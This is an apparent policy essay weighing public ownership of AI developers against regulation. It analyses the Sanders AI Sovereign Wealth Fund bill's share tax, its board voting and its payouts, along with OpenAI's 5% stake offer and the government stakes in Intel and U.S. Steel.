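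The obvious reply is that customers can leave. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that companies should respond to consumers' demands rather than the government's. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) says that politicians once thought Facebook too dominant to leave in private hands, but teenagers then got bored and went elsewhere. Pettit can accept part of this reply, because he argues (2006) that freedom as non-domination limits property and exchange but isn't hostile to commerce. A person who can easily switch from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't depend much on the goodwill of either company.

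But switching companies doesn't help someone who was never a customer. A patient whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted attack may have no subscription to cancel, and neither may a translator whose clients have replaced her with a model. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) raises a related defense, that users consented to a company's authority when they accepted its terms. Such consent can't justify power over people who accepted no terms. Staff can leave too, but this gives power to researchers rather than to patients or translators.

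Some philosophers doubt that Pettit has identified the right problem. If the capacity to interfere were enough, any group of neighbors who could gang up on a household would dominate it, and nobody would ever be free. Pettit can answer that the neighbors couldn't act with impunity because the police would stop them. Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), argues that the real complaint is about being another person's inferior, and that talk of freedom obscures it. On either account, outsiders have a complaint against a handful of people who can make large decisions about their lives and owe them no explanation.

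### Do AI companies govern people?

Elizabeth Anderson found a similar kind of power in ordinary workplaces. Emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality Freedom from Domination Part 1* (2019) summarizes her view of domination as subjection to someone else's "arbitrary and unaccountable will." In *Private Government* (2017), Anderson says that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private if the rulers treat their decisions as none of the subjects' business. Most American firms are private governments by this definition, and so were absolute monarchies, even though they were states. State ownership would therefore make a company's government public only if the people under it could hold it to account.

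Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing firms, because people have to obey collective decisions in both. Opponents say that workers can quit. Dahl answered that citizens can also emigrate, and that this is no reason to deny them the vote.

Neither writer proposed government ownership as the remedy. Dahl favored firms that employees own and run, each with one vote, and Anderson looked to systems such as Germany's, where workers elect some of the directors. Either reform would give more power to a few thousand AI researchers and engineers. An employee-run OpenAI might be a freer place to work, but it would be no more accountable to the hospital patient.

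Dahl's case for workplace democracy relies on the all-subjected principle, which is narrower than the all-affected principle because it gives a vote only to people who must obey a decision. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, tried to put this principle in its most credible form, and found that it still had serious difficulties and needed the all-affected principle as a supplement. The choice between the two matters a great deal for AI because developers affect billions of people but give orders only to their staff.

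One argument is that AI companies do govern people outside the company. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* points out that private companies already police much of online life where no law applies or nobody enforces it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that the written principles some developers use to train their models lack legitimacy when a company writes them without the community that has to live with the results. If a model helps to decide who gets a loan or what a student learns, its principles begin to resemble laws. The comparison fits some uses of AI well but is a poor fit for others, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

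### Why a say might require ownership

If affected people should have a say and private owners don't give them one, somebody has to provide it, but that doesn't require public ownership. A license, a veto or a right to sue could be enough. Pettit's example of the slave doesn't establish a need for public ownership either. A slave becomes free when the law takes away the master's power over him. Transferring him to a public owner would not free him, just as state ownership did not free Rome's public slaves.

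The case for public ownership therefore depends most on the fourth premise, because without it the argument supports regulation just as well. People who accept the earlier premises often disagree about this one. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders agree with Senator Bernie Sanders that concentrated power, wealth and control is the most urgent risk from AI, but reach a very different conclusion about what to do. Aguirre wants legal caps on computing power and strict liability for the most dangerous systems. *Public Constitutional AI* proposes that the public help write the principles, which doesn't require public ownership of the computers.

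The best evidence for the premise is research, cited in *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), showing that regulators concentrate on AI systems that are already in use. By then the developer has made the main design choices, and their effects are hard to undo. An owner is present when engineers make those choices. Ackerman's point about visibility also supports the premise, since regulators can't easily write rules about work they can't see.

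But this shows only that regulation has come late so far. A legislature could require inspectors in the laboratory or approval before a training run starts. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a new system of checks and balances rather than public ownership. To establish the premise, supporters would have to show that such rules would fail even if a government wrote and enforced them seriously, which is a practical question that philosophy can't answer.

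The conclusion also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that a government owner would give the public a say. If officials used an owner's powers in secret, citizens would still have none. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects from the left on different grounds, arguing that employers want AI because it makes labor cheap and that a change of owner would not alter this. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, are more hopeful, and say that critics of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends" these stakes bring. A stake might well give citizens a reason to take an interest in how a company behaves, but they would also need some way to act on that interest.

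### Would competing owners release too soon?

Another argument for public ownership is that owners who compete for capital and customers will release models sooner than the public would choose, even if every owner is conscientious. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's right to a say. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that the founders of OpenAI and then of Anthropic feared what corporate AI development would do. They presented their laboratories as the trustworthy alternative, but yielded to the same market pressures.

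An invented example shows how this can happen. Two developers, A and B, have each finished a model and can release it now or wait six months for more testing. An early release brings outsiders benefits worth $4 billion but also has a 10% chance of an accident that costs them $100 billion, an average loss of $10 billion. Outsiders therefore lose $6 billion on average from each early release. The table gives each company's profit and the average effect on outsiders, in billions of dollars.

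| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A earns 10, B earns 10, outsiders 0 | A earns 3, B earns 14, outsiders lose 6 |
| **A releases now** | A earns 14, B earns 3, outsiders lose 6 | A earns 6, B earns 6, outsiders lose 12 |

If B waits, A earns 14 by releasing and 10 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 6 by releasing and 3 by waiting. A does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both release and earn 6 each, when each could have earned 10 if both had waited. Everyone's gains and losses add up to 20 if both companies wait and to zero if both release.

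In this version, a single owner of both companies, public or private, would end the race. A private investor who held all the shares would compare total profits of 20, 17 and 12 and tell both companies to wait.

Suppose, though, that customers are eager enough for each company to earn 11 when both release early. The private investor now releases both models, because early release earns 22 and waiting earns 20. Outsiders still lose 12, so the overall gain is only 10, half of what waiting would bring. Only an owner who counts the outsiders' losses would wait. A public fund with orders to maximize its returns wouldn't count them, and its half of 22 is more than its half of 20. A public owner can correct the incentive only if it is willing to give up profit and has the votes to make the companies wait.

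Real companies sometimes wait. In 2026, Anthropic voluntarily held back a model called Mythos, which gave others time to repair security flaws that it could exploit. Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, an opinion column, says Anthropic did this to limit its own liability. In the first version of the table, if courts made each company pay the average accident cost of $10 billion, A would earn 4 by releasing alone and 10 by waiting. If B released, A would lose 4 by releasing too and earn 3 by waiting. Both companies would therefore wait, even under private ownership. Liability works less well for the worst accidents, because a bankrupt company can't pay for them in full.

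The public might also want faster releases than a cautious company would choose, especially of a model that promised new medicines. Aguirre says that large majorities tell pollsters they want slower and more careful development. An elected government might still prefer a popular launch before an election.

Common public ownership would end the race between the companies that the government owned, but not their race with developers in other countries. Governments already compete over AI, and Aguirre describes an arms race in which each nation fears that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. If A were the United States and B were China, A could lose far more than sales by waiting alone. Chinese open-weight models follow so closely that a six-month wait could also use up the whole American lead. A government that owned the American developers would worry about that danger more than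 their shareholders do, and might push the developers to go faster.

Governments can stop a race in ways that companies cannot. Two companies that agreed to delay their products might break antitrust law, but two governments can sign a treaty and inspect each other's data centers. Aguirre thinks that limits on computing power would be enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. However, governments could agree on such limits without owning the developers, and even if the United States owned every American developer, China would not be obliged to agree to anything.

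## How would the Sanders bill put half of the largest AI companies in public hands?

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) would make every large AI company pay a tax in its own shares, big enough to give the government half of the company. A public fund would hold the shares, a federal commission would vote them, and Congress could spend 5% of their value each year on payments and services for the public. To stop American developers from racing each other, an owner would need votes in all of them and a willingness to give up profit, and the fund would have both.

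### Which companies would owe the tax

The tax applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The threshold is based only on receipts, so a company that loses billions would owe the tax too. Four kinds of business count as AI: running AI data centers, making the chips and other equipment inside them, designing or making advanced robots, and developing, distributing or selling any AI model that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train.

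These definitions reach well beyond the frontier developers. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), they cover companies including Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. A data center that draws more than 20 megawatts and uses liquid cooling counts even if it only runs weather forecasts. The bill defines a robot as any machine that uses AI to do commercial work with some independence, which would probably include a self-steering tractor.

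The full obligation also takes effect as soon as a company crosses the threshold. A young company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, but at $201 million it would owe half of its ownership, so its owners would have a strong reason to turn customers away. Splitting the company in two wouldn't help them, because the bill adds up the receipts of companies under common control.

A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business within 90 days of the bill becoming law, or within 90 days of crossing the threshold if that happens later. The tax would fall only on the AI business. After the split, the AI company could not own or lend to any other kind of business, belong to a company that has one, or share an officer or director with one. Google would have to spin off DeepMind, and Musk could no longer run both xAI and the rocket business that bought it. OpenAI's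 board could apparently no longer share members with the board of the foundation that appoints it.

Ninety days is very little time to separate a company's AI business from the rest. AT&T took almost two years to give up its local telephone companies after agreeing to do so in January 1982, and the boundaries of a telephone network are easier to see than those of an AI business. Axios compares the line between AI and non-AI business with the line between online and offline business in 1998, which soon blurred. The bill is also unclear about companies that miss the deadline. One clause imposes the tax on the separated business at the deadline even if the separation is incomplete, while another forbids any tax until the separation is complete.

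A company might try to escape the bill by merging into a foreign one, which tax lawyers call an inversion. The bill would usually still treat the merged company as American if the old shareholders held more than half of it, or if its managers stayed mainly in the United States and it kept at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income there. The rule exempts companies with substantial business in their new home country. It would not stop researchers from resigning and starting a new developer abroad.

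### Paying a tax in new shares

The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank that opposes the bill, explains the share arithmetic in *An End to AI Competition*. The shares must be newly issued, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 and give them all to the fund, which would then own half of the 200. Issuing only 50 would give the fund a third of the company.

Existing shareholders keep all their shares, but someone who held 10 of the original 100 now holds 10 of 200, so their stake falls from 10% to 5%. If the company was worth $1 billion both before and after the tax, the value of that stake falls from $100 million to $50 million.

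The bill overrides any company rule that limits the number of shares or requires a vote to issue more. It also makes the company issue new shares in each class, so where a founder has shares with extra votes, the fund would receive as many of those as already exist. If SpaceX's AI business kept SpaceX's share structure after the split, Musk's 82.3% of the votes would fall to about 41%.

A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes the tax as one-time, but the tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for its employees. For every share a developer sold to an investor, it would have to give the fund another for free.

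Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion after paying the initial tax, so the fund and the private shareholders have $500 billion each. The developer then raises $100 billion by selling new shares, which makes it worth $1.1 trillion. The fund still owns half, now worth $550 billion. The new investors will expect $100 billion of stock for their money, so the original private shareholders are left with $450 billion, $50 billion less than they had before the sale.

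This rule would be a heavy charge on companies that rely on investors to pay for data centers and on stock to keep researchers. It would push them to borrow or to pay staff in cash instead. But without some rule of this kind, a company could shrink the public's half by issuing more shares to other people.

If a company hands over too few shares, the penalty is based on a stake of 60% instead of 50%, which could give the fund an outright majority. The penalty for filing no tax return is only $1 million, a negligible amount for companies of this size.

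### What half the votes would allow

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. The president would have to choose four members from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan, and no more than four members may belong to one party. But the Speaker and the majority leader both lead the majority in their chamber, and they must consult a committee's senior minority member for only five of the seats. They need not consult anyone for the chair and vice-chair. Members would serve five years, and to keep them independent of the White House, the bill would let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

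The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The companies would have to stay solvent but not maximize profits, so the fund could accept lower profits for the sake of safety. The five goals can conflict, since a model that makes hospitals safer might also put their clerks out of work, and the bill doesn't rank them.

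The fund's directors would have to advance these five goals inside each company, even if that reduced its profits. Directors normally owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who can sue if a director puts someone else's interests first. Under the bill, nobody could sue the fund's directors for pursuing the goals or challenge a board decision on that ground. The American Action Forum objects that this immunity also covers private directors who vote with the fund's directors. It also objects that fear of government retribution could change how private directors vote.

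Some immunity is hard to avoid, because a public director who could be ruined by a lawsuit for delaying a profitable release wouldn't be much use to the public. But immunity would also remove shareholders' protection against a director who delays a release for a bad reason and claims it was for public safety.

Sanders cares more about these votes than about the money, and called 50% representation "the more important point" in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*. He said that when billionaires wanted to do something harmful, the public's representatives would tell them they couldn't. In his June 1 floor speech, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), he promised the government equal representation on each board, with power to block harmful decisions and push for helpful policies.

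With half the seats on a board, the fund's directors could block proposals that need a majority, but they couldn't pass their own without another director's vote. On a board of ten, hiring a new chief executive takes six votes, so the fund's five directors could block a candidate they distrust but couldn't install one of their own. If the chief executive already had the authority to release new models and was about to release a dangerous one, the five could move to stop it, but if the other five opposed them, the motion would fail 5 to 5 and the release would go ahead. The fund's directors could veto releases only if the company's rules required the board's approval beforehand, and changing the rules would take a sixth vote.

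Read literally, the bill could also deadlock Anthropic's shareholders. It would make the company issue the fund a copy of the special share that the Long-Term Benefit Trust uses to elect most of the board. The trust and the fund would have one vote each, so they would have to agree to elect any of those directors. Directors usually stay in office until their successors are elected, so a stalemate would favor the current directors. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a court can appoint a custodian when shareholders are too divided to elect a board, but Sanders probably doesn't want a judge to settle who runs Anthropic.

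At a company with many small shareholders, though, half the votes could give the fund control. Companies usually fill contested board seats by counting only the votes cast, and many small investors never vote. If the fund casts all 100 of its votes and private shareholders cast only 90 of their 100, the fund can win every seat. Even Musk, with his 41%, would need all the other private votes to tie. The bill also tells the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, so public representation could exceed the equal share that Sanders promised. Mergers and other decisions that require a majority of all shares would still need some private support.

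At least every quarter, the commission would have to publish a complete record of its votes as a shareholder. Its other disclosure requirement, a yearly report on what commissioners do as members of company boards, has a drafting error, because another clause bars commissioners from sitting on those boards. As written, the report wouldn't have to cover the directors the commission appoints.

### One shareholder in every competitor

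The fund would own half of every company in the industry, so it would gain little when one of them won a customer from another. Economists call this common ownership, and they worry that such an owner would welcome higher prices and less competition among its companies.

Federal law does not generally forbid common ownership, contrary to what the American Action Forum says. Large index funds legally own shares in nearly every big American company. But an index fund typically holds around a tenth of a company or less and doesn't put its own people on the board, whereas the bill's fund would put its people on the board of every competitor.

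The group's more specific objection concerns section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, which bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. The commission could send different people to each board, but they would all have the same instructions, and the American Action Forum expects them to vote alike. Federal antitrust officials have argued in other cases that an investor can violate section 8 even if it sends different people to rival boards. Sanders's bill doesn't exempt the fund from the Clayton Act.

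The bill tries to deal with the problem by forbidding the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, how they compete. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when every representative has the same goals. That seems too pessimistic about price-fixing, since courts have long experience with it.

The ban causes more trouble for safety, because when to release a model is one of the most important competitive decisions a developer makes. In the earlier example of two racing developers, a common owner helped only by making both wait. If the commission voted for a six-month delay at both companies, it would be coordinating how they compete, but if it voted for a delay at only one, the other would take the delayed company's customers.

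The bill therefore creates a common owner but forbids the action that would make it most useful in a race. The commission could say that it judged each model separately and reached the same decision by coincidence, but the ban covers effects as well as intentions. Congress could fix this by exempting safety decisions, though it would then have to prevent the commission from describing ordinary collusion as safety.

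### The $7 trillion and the $1,000 check

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 share prices. Since the fund would own half of the taxed companies, they would have to be worth $14 trillion. Companies that do little except build AI models were worth much less. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to an AP story carried by Newsday. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) puts the chipmaker Nvidia at $5 trillion. Together, those two are worth about $6 trillion, so the other $8 trillion would have to come from OpenAI, other chip and data-center companies, and AI businesses split off from large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The press release doesn't list the companies behind the estimate.

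A yearly payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million people. Much of that would come from chips and data centers. A half stake in Anthropic, at its June value, would contribute about $70 of each person's payment.

The calculation also assumes that investors would pay as much for these companies after the government took half the votes. If they lost 30% of their total value, the payment would be about $720. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a check, and Congress could spend the money on housing or health care instead.

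A larger difficulty is that a company's market value isn't cash it can pay out. According to Roll Call, Sanders said the money would come from shareholder dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Dividends also go to every shareholder, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. Developers still raising money for data centers won't have that much to spare.

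Prospect points out that most of the profitable technology giants don't earn their profits from AI itself. Apple sells phones and Microsoft sells software, and the separation rule would leave those businesses outside the fund. Nvidia does profit from AI, but it also invests in companies that use the money to buy its chips, so its profits depend partly on the AI boom.

The bill seems to let the fund's commission sell shares to raise cash. Axios and Roll Call both report that sales would be prohibited, but the text prohibits only payouts that would require a sale. If the commission sold 5% of the fund's holding every year to pay for the checks, the fund's half of each company would shrink to about 30% in ten years. That would reduce its voting power, which Sanders considers more important than the money.

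### Who would bear the losses?

Sanders argues that the public can't lose on the deal. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he told reporters (Munis 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). The government would have no investment to lose if the courts let it take the shares without compensation.

His office also claims that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is wrong because shareholders bear the loss when a company's value falls, and the fund would hold half of the shares. If the fund shrank from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, the payment would drop from about $1,000 to about $500. A family would still be better off than if it had never received a check, but that would be little comfort if it relied on the full amount.

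Some people would lose money because pension funds and retirement accounts also own stock in these companies, as Axios notes. Someone with $10,000 of AI stock in a retirement account would lose around $5,000 at once and need about five years of full payments to recover it. People with no savings would gain from the first payment, so the bill would still shift wealth toward poorer people.

The government might also end up rescuing failing AI companies. The bill prohibits using the fund's money for this, but Congress could use ordinary taxes, and it would be under more pressure to do so if voters' checks depended on share prices. Schneier on Security argues that a government that profits from Nvidia's growth also has a reason to remove regulations and suppress competition. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says the government already buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and can't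 stay neutral if it owns part of them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

The economist Dean Baker calls himself a big fan of Sanders but wants him to drop the idea. Baker thinks that AI is probably in a huge bubble and that a fund would end up passing more money to Musk and Zuckerberg. *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* doesn't explain how this would happen, and the worry fits a fund that buys shares better than one that gets them free. Baker also objects that no progressive should want to give President Trump more power over private companies. He would rather have all companies pay their income tax in non-voting shares, so that a 25% tax rate would give the government 25% of the stock. The public would then share in the profits, but officials would not gain the voting power that Sanders values most in his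 own plan.

### Progress in Congress

Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. In mid-August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed no further action and still listed him as the only sponsor. By December the bill had only weeks left, because bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, and this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

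The idea is more popular with the public than with legislators. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans said that AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). Munis reports that Altman asked to meet Sanders that month and told him that the public should have equity in AI companies, but that he couldn't support 50%. Sanders told NPR that he saw a path to passage, beginning with voters electing different people to Congress.

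In September he announced a separate bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until new safety rules exist, and require developers to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). That bill would let the government stop a dangerous release without owning any shares, while under S. 4825 it could own half the company and still lose a tied vote.

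## What do small government stakes give the public?

Several proposals from 2026 would give the government a far smaller share of AI companies than the half Sanders wants, and few or no shareholder votes. AI companies suggested some of these plans, and the Trump administration already holds similar stakes in other industries.

### OpenAI's offer and the 5% plan

In *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, Deutscher (2026) reports that the Public Wealth Fund OpenAI proposed in April 2026 would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households. Tech Policy Press criticizes OpenAI's policy paper for leaving the fund's mechanisms vague. OpenAI itself describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

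Altman was more specific in private. Avcioglu's *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (2026) reports that he first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. His 5% plan of July 2026 also covered Anthropic, Google and Meta. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, FT reports* (2026) says the shares would go into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI would donate its shares, so the government wouldn't have to borrow to buy them.

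Anthropic has been more cautious. Its *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) lists national wealth funds with stakes in AI among ideas for a future of dramatic job losses, but says the ideas aren't necessarily the company's positions. In June 2026, Anthropic published recommendations tied to the unemployment rate. For unemployment of about 5%, it recommends letting people hold stakes in AI companies through existing government-backed savings accounts. It mentions "sovereign wealth models" only for unprecedented unemployment, where it is less sure of the right answers (*Policy on the AI Exponential*).

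Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Bessent's plan would give each child a small private investment and give adults nothing directly. Under Lutnick's, the government would keep the shares and decide how to spend the income.

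Both plans had practical problems. The children's accounts can hold only index funds, so the government would have to either change the rules or sell the AI shares and deposit the cash. Semafor reports that officials had abandoned the broader idea of a sovereign fund in 2025 because of concerns about the national debt.

By early December 2026, nobody had announced an agreement for the US government to own part of a frontier developer. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly to the proposal in June, and Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, called it a "head-scratcher." By then Trump was talking about a stake in Nvidia instead. He hadn't discussed the idea with the company, and Bessent argued that Nvidia didn't need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

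### Six dollars a year

OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If the government sold the stake and divided the money among 340 million people, each would get a single payment of about $125. If it kept the stake and paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would get about $6 a year. Bessent's plan would give the money to roughly 73 million children, or about $580 each.

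Stakes in more companies would pay the public more, though not enough to replace anyone's wages. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price in November, so a 5% stake would add $75 billion. The two stakes together would pay about $17 a person each year. To pay everyone $1,000 a year on the same terms, the government would need 5% of companies worth $136 trillion in total.

The fund would need to raise cash even to pay the $6. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor he expects no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time," so the fund would probably have to sell shares to make the payments.

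A donated stake would dilute existing shareholders, including the OpenAI Foundation. If the foundation still owns about a quarter of the company, more than $10 billion of the $42.6 billion would in effect come from a charity that is already supposed to spend its money for the public's benefit.

A purchased stake would be worth much less to the public. Prospect reports that economists on the left and right object that a government with a deficit would have to borrow the money. At 4% interest, borrowing $42.6 billion would cost $1.7 billion a year. The fund would pay out $2.1 billion, so about a dollar a person would be left.

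### What the government got from Intel

The best-documented American example is Intel, the chipmaker. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay $8.9 billion for a 9.9% stake, buying 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants the government had awarded Intel but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program for making military chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*. Taxpayers therefore got stock for money that the government had largely already promised Intel.

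The government's Intel stake has done very well financially. Its value rose as high as $61 billion in 2026, then fell to about $41 billion by late October in a selloff, according to Mint. That still left a paper gain of about $32 billion, or $94 for each American. The drop from the peak took only a few weeks and erased another $59 per person. The public hasn't been paid any of the gain, and the gain doesn't show that government ownership made Intel a better company.

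The Intel deal gave the public almost no say in the company. Intel describes the government's investment as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government also agreed to vote for the board's candidates and proposals and against anything the board doesn't recommend, with limited exceptions, according to Intel's August 2025 filing.

This promise makes Intel's board harder to defeat. If every shareholder votes and a proposal needs more than half of all the votes, the board's opponents would have to win about 55.5% of the 90.1% of shares that the government doesn't own. Intel warned investors that the government's stake reduces other shareholders' voting rights, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*. A 5% stake in Alphabet or Meta on these terms would add the public's votes to those of founders who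 already have a majority.

The government does have financial influence over whether Intel keeps majority ownership of the business that makes chips for other companies. It received a warrant, which is a right to buy about 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but it can use the warrant only if Intel gives up that majority. At October's share price of roughly $95, using it would earn the government about $18 billion at the expense of the other shareholders. Intel can still sell the business, but the warrant gives those shareholders a strong reason to oppose a sale.

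How the government got the stake also shows why "passive" can be misleading. Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, and days later asked him for 10% of the company. Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job," Trump said afterwards, according to WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*. Board papers from a shareholder lawsuit show that a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation," according to Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*. The papers also record advice that refusing would have consequences, and that the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration.

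The full notes of Intel's board meetings remain sealed, so the company's account is incomplete. But the government had great influence over Intel before it owned any shares, because it controlled the company's grants, and its promise to vote with the board doesn't remove that influence.

### Vetoes at U.S. Steel

The government's golden share in U.S. Steel gives it vetoes over important decisions but no claim on profits, almost the reverse of its Intel stake. The government got the share in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, move jobs or production abroad, cut promised investments or close certain plants early. The share gives Trump personal power over these decisions, according to The Edge Singapore.

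The veto had an effect within months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but reversed the decision after the administration objected. An AI golden share could work the same way if it covered events as easy to see as a plant closure, such as moving a data center abroad or selling the company to a foreign buyer. A safety veto would be harder to apply and would also require a right to inspect the company's models.

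The administration has made many other deals. Mint counts 43 announced deals involving shares or warrants, and reports a Council on Foreign Relations estimate of about $30 billion in spending. Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 41 companies, but only 15 of those deals had closed as of November. Four more had partly closed, and 22 had only been announced. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer."

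Congress doesn't know all the terms either. A Senate defense bill would make the Pentagon hand over the unredacted terms of its past investments, according to the Cato Institute. It would also let the Pentagon buy stakes through 2037 in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, but it doesn't list AI developers.

### State shareholders in other countries

In China, a very small stake can give the state considerable control over a company. In 2021 a company owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance is best known for TikTok, but it also develops AI models. Such holdings, known as special management shares, are meant to give the state influence over what the company publishes. By contrast, the US government's 9.9% stake in Intel came without a board seat.

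China uses other investments to finance AI. State-backed investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, in January 2025. Two months later, investment companies belonging to several Chinese cities put money into Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models. The special shares add less to the state's power than they might elsewhere, because officials can put heavy pressure on a company without owning any of it. A director does get early knowledge of the company's plans.

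Abu Dhabi's investments in OpenAI and other foreign developers, made mostly through MGX, may also help it get computing power at home. In January 2025, MGX became one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-center venture. Four months later, OpenAI announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi with G42, a local company that helped found MGX. The investment probably made OpenAI a more willing partner, though OpenAI also had commercial reasons to build there.

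A foreign shareholder has little protection against the government where the developer is based. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Khaleej Times reports. The government owned no Anthropic stock and didn't need any to issue the order, and no fund in Abu Dhabi or Singapore could have used shareholder votes to block it.

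The Indian government gives domestic AI companies money and access to computing power. In return, it may receive a small share of one of them, Sarvam AI, according to reports that Kalash cites. He thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that a government that pays some of a company's early costs has the same kind of claim as any other early investor. OpenAI's offer is different because the US government would receive the shares without having paid for them.

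### Shareholder, regulator and customer

A government that owns part of a developer would also regulate it and buy its services, and these roles can conflict. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion around the time of the June order. If Washington had owned 5% and the order had cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the government would have lost about $4.8 billion through its own decision. Officials would also have known about the order before other investors did. Trump has joked that a government stake in Nvidia could lead to an insider-trading case, but the problem would be real if an agency sold shares just before announcing new restrictions.

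A loss of $4.8 billion is less than a thousandth of annual federal spending, so a 5% stake shouldn't give the government a strong financial reason to go easy on a company. The government already has a larger interest in corporate profits through the 21% federal income tax. But share prices attract more attention than tax receipts. Trump regularly boasts about Intel's gains, according to Primack, and a president who does that has a political reason to avoid decisions that would lower the price.

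If the government held equal stakes in all the leading developers, it would be less tempted to favor one over another, but it would still be tempted to protect them all from a start-up or from free open-weight models. Government purchasing creates a similar problem. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the president of the American Action Forum, asks who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns stock in one supplier and a competitor offers a better price, the Cato Institute reports.

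Conflicts of interest can also arise without any shares. In August 2025 Trump announced that the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from selling its H20 chips to China (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*). The United States restricts such sales for security reasons, so it now earns money by allowing sales it considers risky. The payment is larger than a 5% shareholder's part of the profits from those sales could be, and the government receives it even if Nvidia pays no dividend.

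Kalash proposes firewalls to keep the government's roles apart. A separate public fund would hold the shares, and no ministry that regulates AI companies or buys from them could control it. The shares would carry limited voting rights or none. Government contracts would go through open tenders with auditable records. Companies with a public shareholder would get no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety law, and no automatic rescue if they failed.

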